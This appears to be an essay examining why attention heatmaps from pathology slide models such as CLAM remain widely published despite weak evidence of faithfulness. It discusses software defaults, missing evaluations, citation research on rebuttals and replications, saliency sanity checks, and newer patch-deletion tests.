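The slide-analysis software CLAM does not draw attention maps automatically, so its defaults can't explain why its users make them. Ecosyste.ms' *CLAM*, a copy of the package's documentation from May 2025, gives separate commands for training a model, testing it and drawing heatmaps. The developers added the heatmap script in May 2021, almost 14 months after creating the repository, and users have to fill in a configuration file before running it.

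Another package, histox, has a function for evaluating slide models that can also produce attention heatmaps, but this option is off by default. So people who publish these maps have chosen to make them.

The software packages influence which map people choose. The general heatmap tool in histox doesn't support multiple-instance models, and its documentation directs users of those models to attention heatmaps instead. In CLAM, someone who has trained a model can produce a finished heatmap figure by running one script. A copy of CLAM's documentation records 1,304 stars and 416 forks on GitHub, which indicate considerable interest but not how many people use the heatmap script.

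Lu and colleagues describe a CLAM model with a separate attention branch for each class, which can produce a different map for each possible diagnosis, but the software defaults to a single branch. This version produces a single attention map for all diagnoses, and someone who had read the article but kept the default setting could easily mistake it for a map specific to the predicted class.

Software documentation also teaches people how to read the maps. The tutorial for Loki2's *Cell-level Multiple Instance Learning* says that attention identifies the regions "most important for classification decisions" and helps users understand what features "drive predictions". Lu and colleagues had written that their heatmaps show the "relative contribution and importance of every tissue region" to the model's predictions, and Li and colleagues used very similar words in 2026. The similar wording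 doesn't prove that anyone copied it, but a student who learns the method from such sources will also learn the claim.

### Explanations without tests

Developers of medical models know they have to offer some kind of explanation. Lu and colleagues list interpretability among the problems that had kept slide models out of clinics and research. They write that methods must be able to locate the "regions used to make predictive determinations", which requires faithfulness. As evidence that their method, CLAM, meets this requirement, they report that its heatmaps highlight features pathologists already use for diagnosis, which shows only that the maps are plausible.

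The kidney study shows how the same standard can influence the choice of method. Besides their attention map, Tam and colleagues wanted a finer map of what mattered inside each structure. They trained a second network and applied three methods from Captum, a free software package: covering up parts of the image, integrated gradients, and a technique that averages over noisy copies. They chose between these by how the maps looked, keeping the first because the other two gave rough maps that were "less intuitive". The first may well have been the best of the three.

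The developers of TinyViT-Batten, the model for a childhood brain disease, replaced raw attention with Grad-CAM for a similar reason, because they found the attention maps diffuse. Someone counting published attention maps would record this as a success for the warnings, although the reason had nothing to do with faithfulness.

Standard training doesn't encourage better maps either. Jung and colleagues point out that it rewards a model for predicting the correct slide label and uses no information about which patches are the evidence. They describe attention weights as "a side effect of training". The publication process may also do little to encourage better maps. An article on a slide model needs an AUROC, which reviewers can compare with those of other models, but the heatmap comes without a number to compare.

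That last step is an inference. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, only three of 42 papers evaluated their explanations, so reviewers evidently accepted many papers without an evaluation. But published papers can't show how often reviewers asked for a test and the researchers declined, or how many papers journals rejected for lack of one. Review reports, regulators' guidance and journals' instructions to authors would be better evidence of what each group demands.

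### Maps that are right often enough

People also keep using attention maps because they sometimes work. In the lymph-node experiments by Chraki and colleagues, ordinary attention agreed closely with the annotated tumour. In the deletion tests on slides, attention came closest to the best methods on detecting lymph-node metastases. This was one of the three tasks on which Lu and colleagues demonstrated CLAM, along with subtyping kidney and lung cancer.

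Early success with metastases may have misled the field about attention heatmaps. A team that first tries the method on metastases will find that the red patches mostly contain tumour. If it then predicts a gene mutation or a patient's survival, it has no annotation to check the map against, and its earlier success gives it a reason to trust the map. This order of events is speculative, but the difference between the tasks is well documented.

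An attention map can highlight the right structures even when the model hardly predicts better than chance. Tam and colleagues show two maps from models that grade scarring of the glomeruli, the kidney's tiny filters. Most of the glomeruli are red in both maps, and Tam and colleagues conclude that the networks learned to attend to them. But before they added a correction for poorly outlined tissue, their models based on outlined structures had AUROCs of only 0.556 to 0.580 for this grade. With standard errors of about 0.04 to 0.05, these scores are barely distinguishable from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

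The network may have attended to the right region and still failed to recognise the scarring. The map would still help a pathologist find the glomeruli quickly, but using it to support the model's grade would be dangerous, because it makes an unreliable prediction look well founded. Confirmation bias adds to the danger, since readers tend to remember the maps that fit their expectations.

*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* suggests a use for attention heatmaps that requires less trust in them. If someone already knows which part of the data is relevant, attention on the wrong part can reveal a problem with the model. But a deep transformer can store relevant information in a place that looks irrelevant, so a suspected problem still needs to be tested.

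### How corrections spread in other sciences

Research on rebuttals suggests that slow correction is normal. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on* (2011) describes a study by Banobi and colleagues of seven prominent fisheries science papers that were published in *Nature* or *Science* and later rebutted. The original papers received as many citations after the rebuttals as before, and only 5% of nearly 3,000 citations were critical.

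According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice*, other papers cited the seven originals 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals 323 times, an average of 426 citations per original and about 13 per rebuttal. Part of this gap is because the rebuttals came later and had less time to be cited, but the originals still received 17 times as many citations per year.

Banobi and colleagues also examined how citing papers used the rebuttals. Most papers that cited a rebuttal were neutral about the original, and papers that cited no rebuttal accepted the original uncritically. Some papers cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the paper it criticised, so the researchers had to add a category for them. Huang and colleagues make a milder distortion of this kind in their survey, where they describe a finding that attention and influence often rank words differently as a lack of linear correlation.

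These results don't apply directly to attention heatmaps. The fisheries rebuttals were obscure compared with the papers they criticised, while the warning by Jain and Wallace became a standard reference in surveys of explanation methods. That warning also criticised a practice, and researchers can draw heatmaps without citing any paper that defends doing so, so citation counts would not include these uses.

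Rebuttals did better in less prominent journals, where they averaged 7.2 pages, than in *Nature* and *Science*, where they averaged 1.7. The Scholarly Kitchen suggests that specialist journals are also more likely to reach the scientists who work on the subject. If so, a long deletion study in a journal for medical image analysis could do more to change how heatmaps are used than another paper at a language-processing conference. This is weak evidence at best, because it comes from only seven original papers.

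Psychology offers larger samples because teams have repeated many published experiments. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* follows 98 articles from 2008 that other researchers tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. Failed replications reduced later citations by only 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, and this effect was not significantly different from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.

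*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) reports a more hopeful result for 228 papers that failed to replicate. It estimates an average citation decline of 14% over 14 years and finds that the decline grew with time. Coupé therefore says the evidence is mixed on whether citations correct science.

The two psychology estimates are closer than their conclusions suggest. A 9% decline could grow to 14% over the years, and the larger sample makes a modest effect easier to detect. Even a 14% decline would leave a discredited paper with 86% of the citations it would otherwise have received. A failed replication is also much clearer evidence against a paper than anything the dispute over attention produced. It would therefore be surprising if a contested warning from another field had ended the use of attention maps within a few years.

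### The saliency checks of 2018

Saliency maps, which colour the pixels of an image by their estimated importance, are a closer parallel. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed sanity checks for them. One check replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. If the map hardly changes afterwards, it can't be showing what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines, failed this check, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed.

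A thought experiment can apply the same idea to a slide model by reversing the sign of every number in the final layer $c$. If the layer is linear and has no constant term, the output changes from $y$ to $-y$, so every slide that the model classified as cancerous is now classified as healthy, and vice versa. The attention heatmap does not change, because the model computes the attention weights without using $c$. The colours would reverse in a map of the contributions $a_k s_k$.

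The saliency check was more practical than the warning about attention because anyone could run it on their own network without annotations and use the results to decide which methods to drop and which to keep. Jain and Wallace gave reasons to distrust attention as an explanation but no replacement that a pathologist could adopt immediately.

Medical researchers can justify continuing to print Grad-CAM maps by pointing out that the method passed the checks, so its continued use in medicine does not show that they ignored them. However, passing only means that the map depends on what the network learned. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM averaged over the classes was no better than a random ranking. A better measure of the checks' effect would be how many medical imaging papers after 2018 still use the methods that failed, and how many run the check on their own model.

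### Signs of change

Slide researchers now have tests made for their data. Patch flipping needs no annotations and works for classification, regression and survival models. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues have published their code along with six explanation methods, which removes much of the programming work that made attention the easiest choice. They also note that researchers had lacked guidance on when to use each method, and their results provide some for the common types of slide model.

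Others have stopped relying on ordinary attention as the explanation. Jung and colleagues train a separate part of the model to select the evidence, and they measure how few patches a decision needs. They criticise several earlier remedies for making heatmaps "more visually convincing" without measuring this. Deleting patches in order of attention in one run and in the selector's order in another would show whether the selector identifies the evidence better than attention does.

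The new tools will matter most if they reach people who never read papers about explanation methods. Whenever someone draws an attention map, a heatmap script could run a deletion test that compares the map's ranking with a random order. For models with a linear final layer, it could also add a map of contributions. The figure would then include a test score that reviewers could ask about even if they had never heard of the dispute.
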